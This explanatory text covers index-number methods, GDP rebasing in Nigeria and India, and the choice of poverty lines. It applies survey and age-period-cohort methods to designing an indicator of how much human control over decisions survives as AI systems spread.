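An index gives each year's value as a percentage of the value in a reference year, so the reference year equals 100. Suppose an index of output stands at 100 in 2020, 110 in 2021 and 121 in 2022. To make 2021 the reference year, statisticians divide every value by 1.1, and the series becomes 90.9, 100 and 110. Output still grows by 10% a year. *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, the manual's chapter on the subject, notes that such a change revises levels but not growth rates.

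Weights determine how much each item counts toward the total, so changing them alters growth rates. If bread output stays flat while radio output doubles, total output grows by 50% when the two have equal weight, but by only 10% when radios have a tenth of the weight. Statisticians usually weight products by price, and they update the prices from time to time because old ones no longer reflect the current economy. Rebasing means moving an index to a newer base year, usually with new weights. Readers need to know whether the weights changed, because a new base year with the same weights only rescales the index, while new weights can also revise past growth rates.

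### Three formulas for the same change

Imagine a village that produces only bread and radios. Radios get cheaper, and the village makes more of them.

| Year | Bread | Radios | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 loaves at $1 | 1 at $100 | $200 |
| 2 | 100 loaves at $1 | 2 at $50 | $200 |
| 3 | 100 loaves at $1 | 4 at $25 | $200 |

The village's income hasn't changed, but it has more radios, so its output has grown. The three most common formulas disagree about how much. In each, *p* is a price, *q* is a quantity, 0 marks the earlier year, *t* marks the later one, and Σ means adding up all the products:

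Laspeyres = Σ*p*₀*q*ₜ / Σ*p*₀*q*₀

Paasche = Σ*p*ₜ*q*ₜ / Σ*p*ₜ*q*₀

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Laspeyres index values both years' output at the earlier prices. In year 3 the village made $500 worth of goods at year 1 prices, compared with $200 in year 1, so output grew by 150%. The Paasche index uses the later prices. At $25 a radio, year 1 output was worth $125 and year 3 output $200, so growth was 60%. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, √(2.5 × 1.6) = 2, so it puts growth at 100%.

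These formulas measure quantities. Swapping the *p*'s and *q*'s gives the matching price indices, which follow the cost of a fixed basket of goods.

The Laspeyres index usually gives the higher figure because buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper, and the index still values it at the old, higher price. The United Nations manual considers neither year's weights better for comparing two periods. It finds the Fisher index the most suitable compromise, but the Fisher index is harder to explain and needs up-to-date weights, which can delay publication.

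### Linking each year to the next

The gap between the formulas tends to widen as the two years get further apart. Chain-linking avoids long comparisons by building a series out of short ones. Statisticians compare year 2 with year 1, then year 3 with year 2, using fresh weights each time, and multiply the results:

index for year 3 = (year 2 ÷ year 1) × (year 3 ÷ year 2)

In the village, each Laspeyres link is 1.5, so the chained index is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Each Paasche link is 1.33, which gives a chained index of 1.78. The two estimates of output growth are now 78% and 125%, instead of 60% and 150%, and the chained Fisher index is still exactly 2.

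Chain-linking compares each year with the one before, but unlike a rolling baseline, it keeps earlier losses in the index. Because the links multiply, an index that starts at 100 and falls by 2% a year for twenty years ends at about 67.

Annual chaining also handles new products better. Almost everything on sale this year was also on sale last year, so statisticians can compare most products directly across the two years. A new product joins the chain once it has been on sale for two periods, and its weight then grows with its sales. In an index with 1990 weights, it might never be counted. The IMF adds in its manual on quarterly accounts that annual chaining avoids the large revisions to past figures that usually follow when a country changes its weights only every five or ten years.

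One drawback of chain-linking is that the parts no longer add up to the whole. At year 1 prices, the village's year 3 output is $100 of bread and $400 of radios. The chained Laspeyres total is $200 × 2.25 = $450, which is $50 less than the sum of its parts. The mismatch tends to grow with distance from the reference year. The total can even grow faster or more slowly than every one of its components. The United Nations manual recommends a note warning readers that the parts don't add up.

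A more serious problem is chain drift, which occurs when prices go up and down repeatedly, a pattern the IMF calls "bouncing". Suppose a shop sells ten packets of coffee and ten of tea a week, all at $2 a packet. In the second week it cuts coffee to $1 and sells thirty packets, while tea sales stay at ten. In the third week prices and sales return to normal. The Laspeyres price index falls to 0.75 in the first link, because the original basket now costs $30 instead of $40. In the second link it rises by a factor of 1.6, because the cost of the second week's larger basket goes from $50 to $80. The chained index is 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, which shows a 20% rise even though every price is back at its original level.

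The Fisher index gives the correct result in this case, but it can drift too. If shoppers had stocked up during the sale and bought only two packets of coffee in the third week, before returning to their usual purchases in the fourth, the chained Fisher index would end almost 10% too low.

Multilateral methods remove this kind of drift by comparing many periods at once. The best known is GEKS, which is named after the initials of four statisticians and was developed for comparisons between countries. It compares January with June through each month in the period, usually with the Fisher index, and takes the geometric mean of the results. If prices and sales in June are the same as in January, the index is exactly 1, whatever happened in between. But each new month adds another comparison, which changes the earlier results. Statistical offices that don't want to keep revising published figures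 calculate the index over a moving window and join the new result to the old series, which can let a little drift back in.

Drift is usually a small problem in annual data because the forces behind long-term price changes, such as new technology, seldom reverse. The manual therefore recommends annual chaining and rules out chaining unadjusted seasonal data more often than that.

### What happened in Nigeria and India

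Nigeria shows how large a revision can become when a country waits too long to rebase. In 2014 its statistics office moved the base year of GDP from 1990 to 2010. The London think tank ODI reports that this raised estimated GDP for 2013 by 89%, from $270 billion to $510 billion, although actual output was unchanged. The new estimate made Nigeria's economy the largest in Africa, ahead of South Africa's.

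New weights were only part of the reason. Kale (2018), in *GDP Rebasing and Re-benchmarking*, distinguishes rebasing, which replaces old prices and weights, from re-benchmarking, which adds economic activities that the old series left out. The statistics office, which Kale ran, did both at once, increasing the number of activities from 33 to 46. According to Oxford Business Group's *Building from a new base in Nigeria*, services went from 23% of the economy to more than 50%, and government debt fell from 19% of GDP to 11% without any repayment. A government that wants to borrow more will welcome such a revision, so its timing deserves scrutiny. Updated purchasing-power data can similarly change the number of people below an international poverty line.

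The revision also varied by year. The new estimate was 59.5% higher than the old one for 2010 and 89% higher for 2013. The old series had therefore been missing growth as well as whole industries, and a single correction factor for all years would have been wrong. Revisions can also lower GDP. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics lists an increase of 62.8% for Ghana and a decrease of 10% for Botswana.

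India's revision was smaller but changed the account of its recent growth. In February 2026, its statistics ministry (MoSPI) replaced a GDP series based on 2011–12 with one based on 2022–23. The figures below come from the ministry's *Press Note on New Series of GDP Estimates with Base Year 2022-23* (2026). The growth rates exclude inflation.

| Financial year | Change in the estimated size of GDP | Growth, old series | Growth, new series |
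|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | −2.9% | – | – |
| 2023–24 | −3.8% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| 2024–25 | −3.8% | 6.5% | 7.1% |

Growth slowed sharply between the last two years in the old series but barely changed in the new one. The ministry had also changed its methods and sources, so the weights don't account for all of the differences. The estimate for trade, hotels, transport and communication in 2022–23 fell by 26%, largely because the ministry began using annual surveys of small businesses instead of carrying forward old survey results with indirect indicators.

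The revision became a political dispute in September 2026. The old series put GDP for April to June 2025 at 86.05 trillion rupees, before adjusting for inflation, and the new series put it at 80 trillion. Hindustan Times' *‘Base year changed, data revised’* (2026) reports that opposition leaders and other critics accused the government of making growth look higher. GDP for April to June 2026 was only 2.6% above the old 2025 figure. That implies GDP of about 88.3 trillion rupees, which is 10% above the new 2025 figure.

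The critics' comparison was invalid because one figure came from the new series and the other from the old. IANS's *'Based on new series'* (2026) reports the ministry's reply, which traces the 2025 figure through each revision, from 86.05 to 80.32, 80.44 and finally 80.00 trillion. Most of the drop came in February, before the disputed quarter began. The ministry estimates a new quarter by applying the growth of more than a hundred indicators to earlier figures, so lowering last year's figure tends to lower this year's too.

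Still, the ministry had not yet published a long series that people could check. It planned to release a back series, which puts earlier years on the new basis, by December 2026, ten months after the switch. MoSPI's *Understanding the New Series of GDP* (2026) explains that Indian statisticians usually recalculate the years back to the previous base year and then splice the series back to 1950–51. In its simplest form, splicing multiplies all the older figures by the ratio of new to old in a year that has both. For 2022–23 that ratio is 0.971. Splicing this way keeps the old growth rates but assumes that the old method was wrong by the same proportion in every earlier year, which Nigeria's figures show is not always true.

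### Weighting decisions made by people

An agency that tracks the share of decisions made by people has to choose weights too. Suppose a bank makes two kinds of decisions, whether to approve a loan and how to rank the offers that customers see on its website.

| | Loans | Made by people | Rankings | Made by people | Overall share made by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 90% | 10 | 10% | 83% |
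| Latest year | 100 | 60% | 900 | 5% | 10.5% |

In the first year, people made 90 loan decisions and one ranking decision, or 91 of all 110 decisions. In the latest year, they made 60 and 45, or 105 of 1,000. Their overall share fell from 83% to 10.5%, even though they made more decisions.

The result is very different with the first year's volumes of 100 loan decisions and 10 ranking decisions. People would now make 60.5 of the 110 decisions, or 55%. This is the Laspeyres approach, applied to numbers of decisions instead of prices.

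The 10.5% measures how much of the bank's present decision-making people do, while the 55% shows how far they have withdrawn from the work the bank did at the start. The lower figure is the right one for someone worried about whether people still run the bank. It would mislead someone checking whether loan officers have lost their role, because most of the drop comes from the growth in rankings. The changed mix accounts for 44 points of the 72-point fall, and the other 28 remain when volumes are held fixed.

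That split depends on the choice of weights, as it did in the village. If both years are weighted by the latest year's volumes, people's share would have fallen from 18% to 10.5%. The withdrawal within each kind of decision then accounts for only 7.5 points of the actual fall, and the changed mix of decisions accounts for the rest. The two methods are closer in relative terms, with people's share falling by 34% using the first year's volumes and by 42% using the latest year's. The Fisher average of the two is 38%.

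Chain-linking would keep these weights up to date, but it can miss changes caused by a shift in the mix of decisions, which matters more here than in GDP. Suppose people had kept 90% of loan decisions and 10% of ranking decisions throughout. A chained index that compares each kind of decision with itself would have stayed at 100 every year, while people's overall share fell from 83% to 18% as ranking decisions multiplied. If AI takes over mainly by making new kinds of decisions that people never made, such an index will miss it. The agency should therefore always publish the overall share at current volumes beside any chained index.

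Counting decisions also treats a website ranking as equal to a loan. If one loan matters as much as 100 rankings, the overall share falls from 90% to 55% instead of from 83% to 10.5%. GDP statisticians can use market prices to weigh bread against radios, but decisions have no prices. An agency could weight decisions by the money at stake or the number of people affected, and it should show how much the result changes under other reasonable weights. No weighting measures whether the people who made those decisions could really have decided otherwise.

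### Rules for changing a series

An agency should run the old and new methods side by side for at least one full year before it switches. Suppose its old method puts the human share at 50% in 2032 and a new, more complete count puts it at 40%. Without the overlap, the switch would look like a ten-point fall. Having both figures for 2032 lets the agency correct for this by multiplying the older figures by 0.8. Several years of overlap are better because the agency can check whether the ratio holds steady. If it is 0.8 one year and 0.6 the next, no single factor can join the two series, and the agency should mark a break in the series instead.

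The publisher should release the old and new series together, as India's statistics ministry (MoSPI) did for three years of GDP, and have the longer back series ready on the day of the switch. If it also publishes the number of decisions of each kind and the share made by people, critics can apply their own weights. It should explain how much of the difference between the two series comes from new weights, new data and new categories. Nigeria and India changed several of these at once, which made the effect of each hard to see.

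Every published edition of a series, which statisticians call a vintage, should stay available unchanged. MoSPI could answer its critics because it could point to each earlier figure and the date it appeared. If it had overwritten the 86.05 trillion figure, nobody could have checked its explanation. For an indicator of human influence, an outside archive should hold the copies, because the agency being assessed may want its older, less flattering figures to disappear.

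Finally, the agency should fix the dates of revisions before it knows their results. Otherwise, officials may revise in a year when new weights happen to hide a loss. The United Nations' *Communicating and Disseminating Macroeconomic Statistics* (2024) recommends a predetermined schedule, with advance notice of the reasons and, where possible, of the likely size of the change. The agency could reasonably update the weights every year and review the categories every five years.

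## Deciding whether the line should move with society: poverty lines

A poverty line is the income below which a household counts as poor. Governments sometimes change this standard itself, whereas statisticians who rebase GDP change the weights but still try to measure the same thing. Many rich countries raise their poverty lines whenever typical incomes rise, on the view that people are poor if they can't live as others around them do. They still have records of the older, lower standard, so the change is deliberate rather than a result of forgetting. But if typical incomes fall, the line can fall too, and the poverty rate may then not show that people have become poorer.

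### Absolute, relative and anchored lines

An absolute line is meant to represent the same purchasing power in every place and year. The best known is the World Bank's international poverty line, which defines extreme poverty. It dates to 1990, when researchers found that six very poor countries had national poverty lines worth about $1 a day. In June 2025, the Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the new line, together with new price and survey data, raised the estimate of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million.

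To set the line, the Bank converted the national lines of 23 low-income countries into a common currency, adjusting for local prices, and took the median. This was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. Inflation alone would have raised the line only to $2.38, according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025). About 540 million people lived on less than $2.38 in 2024, compared with 817 million on less than $3.00.

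Economists at the World Bank say that the higher line mostly reflects better measurement rather than rising ambitions. Several low-income countries, mainly in West Africa, improved their household surveys, which then recorded consumption that the old surveys had missed, and raised their poverty lines to match. Otherwise, some people would have been counted as leaving poverty only because the survey had changed. This is a good reason to raise the line in those countries. But in a country that still uses an older survey, some people may fall below the higher line only because the survey misses part of what they consume.

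In *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (The India Forum, 2025), poverty researcher Michail Moatsos criticizes the World Bank for changing its poverty line twice since a commission on global poverty advised it to leave the line unchanged until 2030. Each change also alters the estimates for earlier years. The Bank's estimate of India's poverty rate in 2011 has been 22.8%, 16.2% and 27.1% in successive versions.

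A relative poverty line moves with typical incomes. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. The share of people below the line can reach zero, because everyone could have at least 60% of the median. But that share doesn't change when all incomes grow or shrink by the same proportion.

An anchored line is a relative poverty line from a past year, adjusted since then only for inflation. Britain publishes one called "absolute low income". In March 2026, the government moved its anchor year from 2010–11 to 2024–25 and began using benefit records instead of survey answers. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Households Below Average Income* (2026) shows that together, these changes raised the share of children below the line in 2023–24, after housing costs, from 23% to 30%. The benefit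 records revealed income that people had not reported, which lowered measured poverty, but the newer line raised it by more.

The minister Diana Johnson (2026) told Parliament that the government updates the anchor year every 10 to 15 years to keep the line relevant to modern incomes. An anchored line is therefore a baseline that stays fixed only until the next update. The drawback of updating is that the anchored and relative rates are identical by definition in the new anchor year, and a slow loss can take years to separate them again.

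### What happens when incomes fall

Suppose a recession lowers a country's median income from 20,000 to 18,000. A poverty line set at 60% of the median falls from 12,000 to 10,800. A household whose income stays at 11,000 is counted as poor before the recession but not after it. If the line were anchored at 12,000, the household would be counted as poor both times.

Britain went through a mild version of this in 2010–11. Cribb, Joyce and Phillips (2012), in *Living Standards, Poverty and Inequality in the UK*, report that median income fell by 3.1%, from £432 to £419 a week, which lowered the 60% line from about £259 to £251. Poorer households lost income too, but proportionally less, so the number of people in relative poverty fell by 500,000, while the number below a line anchored in 1996–97 rose by 200,000. The next year, incomes fell by similar proportions at all levels. The Institute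 for Fiscal Studies found that relative poverty hardly changed, but the number of people below 60% of the 2010–11 median rose from 9.8 million to 10.8 million.

In Greece, the two measures moved much further apart. Average disposable income fell by 42% between 2009 and 2014. *Decomposing Poverty in Hard Times* (Andriopoulou, Kanavitsa and Tsakloglou, 2020) reports a relative poverty rate of 19.8% in both 2007 and 2016, with a modest rise in between. In 2013, 48% of Greeks were below the 2007 poverty line adjusted for inflation.

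The relative rate correctly showed that the share of people far behind the middle had not changed much. But those below the line had fallen further behind, and a measure of their shortfall was 24% higher in 2016 than in 2007. The anchored line was a better guide to hardship. An index of material deprivation, which doesn't depend on either income line, rose by almost 80% over the same period.

### Lines that move part of the way

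The economists Ravallion and Chen, in *Weakly Relative Poverty*, call a line "strongly relative" if it is always the same share of average income. They find it hard to accept that poverty in a country like China would stay the same if everyone's income grew at the same rate. They propose that when all incomes rise by the same proportion, measured poverty must fall, and when all incomes fall by the same proportion, it must rise. A weakly relative line meets this condition because it moves in the same direction as incomes but by a smaller proportion. Their formula is

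line = the larger of *Z* and *a* + *k* × *M*

where *Z* is the cost of basic needs, *M* is the country's average consumption, *k* is a fraction and *a* is a fixed amount. Because *a* stays the same as a country gets richer, the line grows more slowly than average consumption.

The World Bank publishes a line of this kind, called the societal poverty line. In 2017 prices, it was the larger of $2.15 a day and $1.15 a day plus half the median. If the median is $10 a day, the line is $6.15. If every income then doubles, the line rises to $11.15, so someone who goes from $6 to $12 leaves poverty. A strongly relative line would double along with incomes, so that person would still be poor.

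A weakly relative line also falls less in a recession. The table shows how three lines, all starting at 12,000, change when the median falls from 20,000 to 18,000.

| Line | After the recession | Household still on 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative: 60% of the median | 10,800 | No longer poor |
| Weakly relative: 4,000 plus 40% of the median | 11,200 | Still poor |
| Anchored before the recession | 12,000 | Still poor |

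This reduces the paradox but doesn't remove it, because a household on 11,500 would still leave poverty without gaining anything.

A single combined line can also obscure which kind of poverty is changing, so readers need the number of people in absolute poverty as well as the total. Ravallion and Chen estimate that half the population of the developing world was poor by their measure in 2005, and that only half of those people were absolutely poor. Between 1981 and 2005, the total number of poor people rose while the number in absolute poverty fell.

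### The exchange between Sen and Townsend

The case for moving the poverty line grew out of a fall in measured poverty that seemed too large to be true. In 1951, researchers in York, England, applied the poverty standard of a 1936 survey and found that the share of working-class people in poverty had dropped from 31% to less than 3%. The sociologist Peter Townsend, using a line 40% above the basic state benefit plus rent, found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960. He argued that the necessities of life are never fixed, because society keeps creating new ones, and that adjusting a standard only for prices would ignore these "new obligations and expectations". For lack of a better rule, he suggested moving the standard in line with average real incomes.

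In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), the economist Amartya Sen agreed that the York result did not show that poverty had been eliminated, but thought Townsend was wrong to abandon the idea of absolute need. Sen distinguished goods from capabilities, which are what a person is able to do. A bicycle is a good, and being able to get around is a capability. Someone with a disability may own a bicycle and still be unable to get around. Sen proposed that poverty is absolute in capabilities but often relative in goods.

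One of Sen's examples comes from Adam Smith, who observed that an eighteenth-century laborer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The laborer needed the shirt because other people had one, but the aim was to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than the neighbors. Similarly, a family without a car may be stranded in a rich country where most people drive and the buses are poor, but manage well in a poorer country with better buses.

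Sen objected that a purely relative measure could miss a disaster that affects everyone. In the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, people needed as much food as before, even though their neighbors were starving too. People tend to need more goods as their society gets richer, but their needs don't shrink as soon as it gets poorer.

Sen also rejected the common practice of using the level of state benefits as the poverty line. A government could then reduce the number of people counted as poor by cutting benefits. Governments also set benefits partly by what they can afford, whereas, in Sen's words, "inescapable poverty is still poverty".

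Townsend replied in 1985 that Sen still underestimated how far society shapes people's needs, including their need for food. They disagreed partly over words, since Townsend wanted people to be able to take part in the life of their community, and Sen counted that as a capability whose cost rises with prosperity. A standard adjusted only for prices does become too low as ordinary life requires more, as Townsend argued. But Sen was right that falling behind others matters because of what it stops people from doing, and that people are still worse off when living standards fall for everyone. On Sen's account, Greece's 19.8% is hard to defend as a measure of poverty.

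Neither argument produces an exact poverty line. Ravallion and Chen point out that Sen's reasoning supports a fixed share of average income only if the cost of taking part in society rises exactly in proportion to that average. That cost would then shrink to almost nothing in the poorest places, which they consider implausible.

### Contesting a decision as systems change

The designer of a human influence indicator can use Sen's distinction to decide what should stay fixed. Suppose the capability is being able to contest a wrongly refused benefit and have the refusal reversed before the rent is due. The means might be a letter, a hearing and an official with the authority to change the decision. These can change while the capability stays the same.

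People sometimes need more than before to keep the same capability. Suppose that in 2027 a benefits office reviews objections within thirty days and keeps paying in the meantime. By 2032, an AI system stops payments on the day it makes a decision. The office still meets its thirty-day standard, but claimants can no longer get a wrong decision reversed before the rent is due. To preserve that capability, the office would have to shorten the limit to perhaps five days or resume payments during the review. Raising the standard for the means is therefore justified, as it was for Smith's linen shirt.

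A claimant's needs may also depend on what other people have. If most people use AI assistants to file objections, the office may close its public counter, leaving someone without an assistant much like Sen's family without a car. If the office starts using AI to defend its decisions, a handwritten letter that would have succeeded in 2027 may fail in 2032.

In other cases people need less. If claimants can correct a wrong income figure by uploading a payslip, many of them will no longer need a hearing. A fall in the number of hearings would then not be a loss, but the office has to show this by testing. In 2027 and again in 2032, an auditor could enter objections to a sample of decisions known to be wrong, using cases of similar difficulty, and record how many the office reverses in time. If the share is 80% in both years, claimants can still get errors corrected as well as before, though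 by different means. If it falls to 50%, they have lost influence. Whether 80% is enough is a separate question about how much control claimants should have.

An office whose results have fallen may argue for a lower standard. It may say that nobody could review so many decisions by hand. That may be true, but it is an argument about feasibility, and a loss of influence still counts even if it was unavoidable. The office may also show that other offices reverse just as few wrong decisions, but this repeats the mistake of using a relative poverty line in a recession.

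The argument from changing means is easiest to abuse when the capability is vague, because almost any procedure can be said to give people "a meaningful say". Before the system changes, the designer should write down who must be able to do what, and by when. New kinds of decisions may call for new capabilities, as Townsend would expect. An agency might add the ability to find out why an AI system ranked one applicant below another. It should report this as a separate series, so that better explanations can't offset a fall in reversals.

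## Asking people what has changed and separating generations

An auditor can file test objections to learn whether an office still corrects its mistakes, but only if the office grants access. A survey can also cover banks, employers and insurers, and it is the only way to find out whether people feel in control. Its results are harder to interpret, because answers depend on people's memories and on what they mean by "control", and either can change while the systems around them stay the same. The population also changes, as young people who grew up with AI replace older people who didn't.

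### Errors in questions about the past

An agency that started measuring late might ask people whether they have more or less control over decisions that affect them than they did ten years ago. This question needs no earlier data, but the answers rely on memory.

Recall error includes forgetting events and misdating them. People often place an event too close to the present, which survey researchers call telescoping. If researchers ask about appeals rejected in the past twelve months and people include those from the past fifteen, the count will be about 25% too high. Researchers can limit this by interviewing people twice and asking the second time only about events since the first interview. An error that stays the same size every year has little effect on the trend.

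Memories of feelings and abilities can be wrong for a different reason. In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people often reconstruct what they used to be like by starting from how they see themselves now and adjusting for how much they assume they have changed. In an earlier experiment by Michael Conway and Ross, students who had taken a study-skills course remembered their old skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. They believed they had improved, although their grades had not.

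The same process can make people miss a real loss of control or perceive one that didn't happen. Someone who assumes that offices have always worked as they do now will remember having little control, which is a form of personal amnesia. Someone who has read that AI is taking over may remember having more control than they did.

Asking people only about the present avoids faulty memory but not response shift, a change in what the scale means to the person using it. Suppose a claimant rates their control at 6 out of 10 in both 2027 and 2032. A 6 meant being able to argue with an official in 2027, but by 2032 it may mean getting a clear explanation from a chatbot.

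Researchers who suspect a response shift sometimes ask for a "then" rating, in which people rate the past again by their present standards. The claimant's yearly ratings show no change, but if they say in 2032 that their control was an 8 in 2027, the "then" rating implies a loss of two points. The claimant's standards may have fallen, or they may be remembering 2027 as better than it was. The two ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

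| Design | What people rate | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-section | A new sample rates the present each time | Response shift, and changes in who makes up the population |
| Panel | The same people rate the present each time | Response shift, people dropping out, and answers that change because of repeated interviews |
| Then-rating | People rate the present and the past in one interview | Recall error and reconstruction |

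### A decline that people always report

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most people said it had declined. The share who said so did not change significantly over those seventy years. Surveys from 59 other countries gave much the same result.

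In one study, 347 Americans used a seven-point scale to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years. The average rating was 5.20 for the year the participant was born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Older participants reported a larger total decline, but only because they were describing more years. In a further study, participants saw no decline in the decades before their own birth, so people of different ages dated the start of the decline to roughly when they were born.

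If morality had been falling, people's ratings of their contemporaries should have fallen too. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about present behavior and character that American surveys had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from about 4.5 million people. On average, the survey year explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. People also misjudged cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Dolan (2023), in *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion*, reports that cooperation had risen by about ten percentage points over several decades, while people who were paid for accurate guesses thought it had fallen by about ten points.

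Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers today and forget bad things from the past faster than good ones. As this would predict, participants thought the people they knew personally had become kinder. The researchers present this explanation as plausible but unproven.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* objects that most questions about specific behavior cover only about 2000 to 2015, a period that may be too short to reveal a slow decline. It also questions the use of explained variation. The share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% in roughly fifty years, yet the year explained only 0.8% of the variation in their answers.

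The arithmetic supports this objection. Answers vary so much within any one year that even a large trend accounts for little of the total variance. On a yes-or-no question, a steady fall from 45% to 30% gives a variance between years of 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019, which is 0.8% of the total variance of about 0.234. By the same calculation, a figure of 0.3% could reflect a change of about nine percentage points. An agency that tracks feelings of control should therefore report the change in percentage points.

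Another explanation for the perceived decline is that each generation judges the present by the standards it grew up with. Someone born in 1940 may care about church attendance and chastity, which matter less to people born later, and would correctly see a decline by those standards. This explanation applies less to Mastroianni and Gilbert's narrower questions about kindness and honesty, though people can define those words differently.

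The evidence that people keep reporting a decline is much stronger than the evidence that no decline took place. But the repeated reports are enough to show that simply asking people about the past isn't a reliable indicator. If most people say "less than before" in every decade, we can't use their answers to tell in which decade they really lost something. People can also misjudge changes in their own work, as software developers did when they estimated how much AI had sped them up.

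Specific questions can mislead as well. The share of Americans afraid to walk alone at night near home was 34% in the 1960s and 37% recently, although recorded violent crime had risen to about two and a half times its 1960s level. Astral Codex Ten suggests that fear rose so little because many people had moved to safer suburbs. Similarly, people who expect to lose an appeal may stop filing. A survey that counts only rejected appeals would then show an improvement, so it should also ask who wanted to appeal but didn't.

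### Anchoring vignettes

A survey can measure response shift by giving everyone the same short descriptions of fictional people to rate. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) call these descriptions anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They serve the same purpose as the frozen models on Chatbot Arena.

King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Participants then answered the same question about five people without clean drinking water. The person with the most say supported an opposition candidate who was likely to win. The person with the least could not vote and suffered in silence.

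King and colleagues tried this in 2002 on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican states. The Chinese participants reported more say in government than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and China had had no such election. But 40% of the Chinese participants rated their own say below that of the man who could not vote. When the researchers compared each participant with the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked higher. The researchers had no independent measure of political influence to confirm the corrected order, but it fits the two countries' politics far better.

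For control over automated decisions, a survey could describe three people whose insurer has used an AI system to refuse a claim:

- **Ana** phones the insurer, and the same day an employee reviews the claim and has the authority to pay it.
- **Ben** can send more documents to the AI system. An employee reviews the claim only if the system refuses it again, which takes a month.
- **Carla** receives no reason for the refusal and can find no way to object.

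Suppose a participant rates all three, and their own situation, from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say).

| | 2027 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 |
| Ana | 4 | 5 |
| The participant | 3 | 3 |
| Position relative to the vignettes | Level with Ben | Between Carla and Ben |

The participant's self-rating has not changed, but they now rate everyone in the vignettes more generously, so by a constant standard they have lost some control. Three vignettes give seven positions, from below Carla (1) to above Ana (7), and this participant has moved from 4 to 3.

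The correction assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. It fails if, for example, they set a higher standard for saying that they themselves have "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the situations the same way, apart from random error. It could fail if young people came to see Ana's phone call as a nuisance instead of a form of control. If many people stop ranking Ana above Ben and Ben above Carla, vignette equivalence may have failed.

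### Age, period and cohort effects

Even corrected answers may differ between generations because of age, period or cohort effects. An age effect comes with growing older. For example, people may learn to deal with officials as they age. A period effect comes with calendar time and reaches people of all ages, who may all lose control as AI spreads. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. For example, one generation may never have expected to talk to an official. This last example is generational amnesia, a cohort effect on people's standards.

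Researchers have trouble separating the three because the year of a survey always equals a person's age plus their birth year. Imagine a score for powerlessness that rises by 2 points every calendar year for everyone. Now imagine that no such change occurs, but people gain 2 points with each year of age, and each birth year starts 2 points higher than the one before. Both accounts produce exactly the same scores:

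| Survey year | Age | Birth year | 2 points per calendar year | 2 points per year of age plus 2 per birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 | 1997 | 20 | 20 + 0 + 0 = 20 |
| 2027 | 40 | 1987 | 20 | 20 + 20 − 20 = 20 |
| 2037 | 30 | 2007 | 40 | 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 |
| 2037 | 40 | 1997 | 40 | 20 + 20 + 0 = 40 |

Many other combinations of age, period and cohort effects fit the data too. Fosse and Winship (2019) show in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* that you can add any number to both the yearly age effect and the yearly cohort effect, subtract the same number from the yearly period effect, and leave every predicted score unchanged. A larger sample doesn't solve this identification problem, because all these combinations would fit equally well even with data on the whole population.

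Following the same people doesn't solve the problem either, because they age a year with every calendar year. The psychologist Julia Rohrer, writing in LIFE Newsletter (2025), simulated a score that rose by 0.4 points per year of age, fell by 0.3 per calendar year and rose by 0.5 per birth year. Following individuals would show a rise of 0.1 a year, while comparing people of different ages in one year would show a fall of 0.1 per year of age, so neither method would recover the true age effect of 0.4.

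The data do determine some combinations of these effects. Following the same people over time gives the sum of the age and period effects, here 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Comparing people of the same age in different years gives the sum of the period and cohort effects, here −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2.

Researchers can also identify departures from a straight line if the effects of age, birth year and date add together. If powerlessness jumps at every age in 2030, neither aging nor birth year can explain it. A slow, steady decline is the change a designer most wants to detect, but it is the hardest to attribute because it produces no such jump.

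However, age, period and cohort effects may not add up. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that treating them as separate and additive is a conceptual mistake, because a cohort effect arises when the same events affect people of different ages differently. For example, if AI changes hiring before pensions, young people will experience the change first. The designer should therefore look at each age group's results before fitting a model to all the groups together.

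### What the main remedies assume

Every method that gives separate figures for age, period and cohort has to add an assumption. The table shows the results of several methods for the example above, in points per year. They all fit the data equally well.

| Method | Added assumption | Age | Period | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on age | Two age groups have the same effect | 0 | 2 | 0 |
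| Constraint on period | Two survey years have the same effect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hierarchical model with random cohort effects | No steady trend across birth years | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Intrinsic estimator, in its simplest form | The combination closest to zero is right | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Bounds | Each year of age adds between 0 and 0.5 points | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 |

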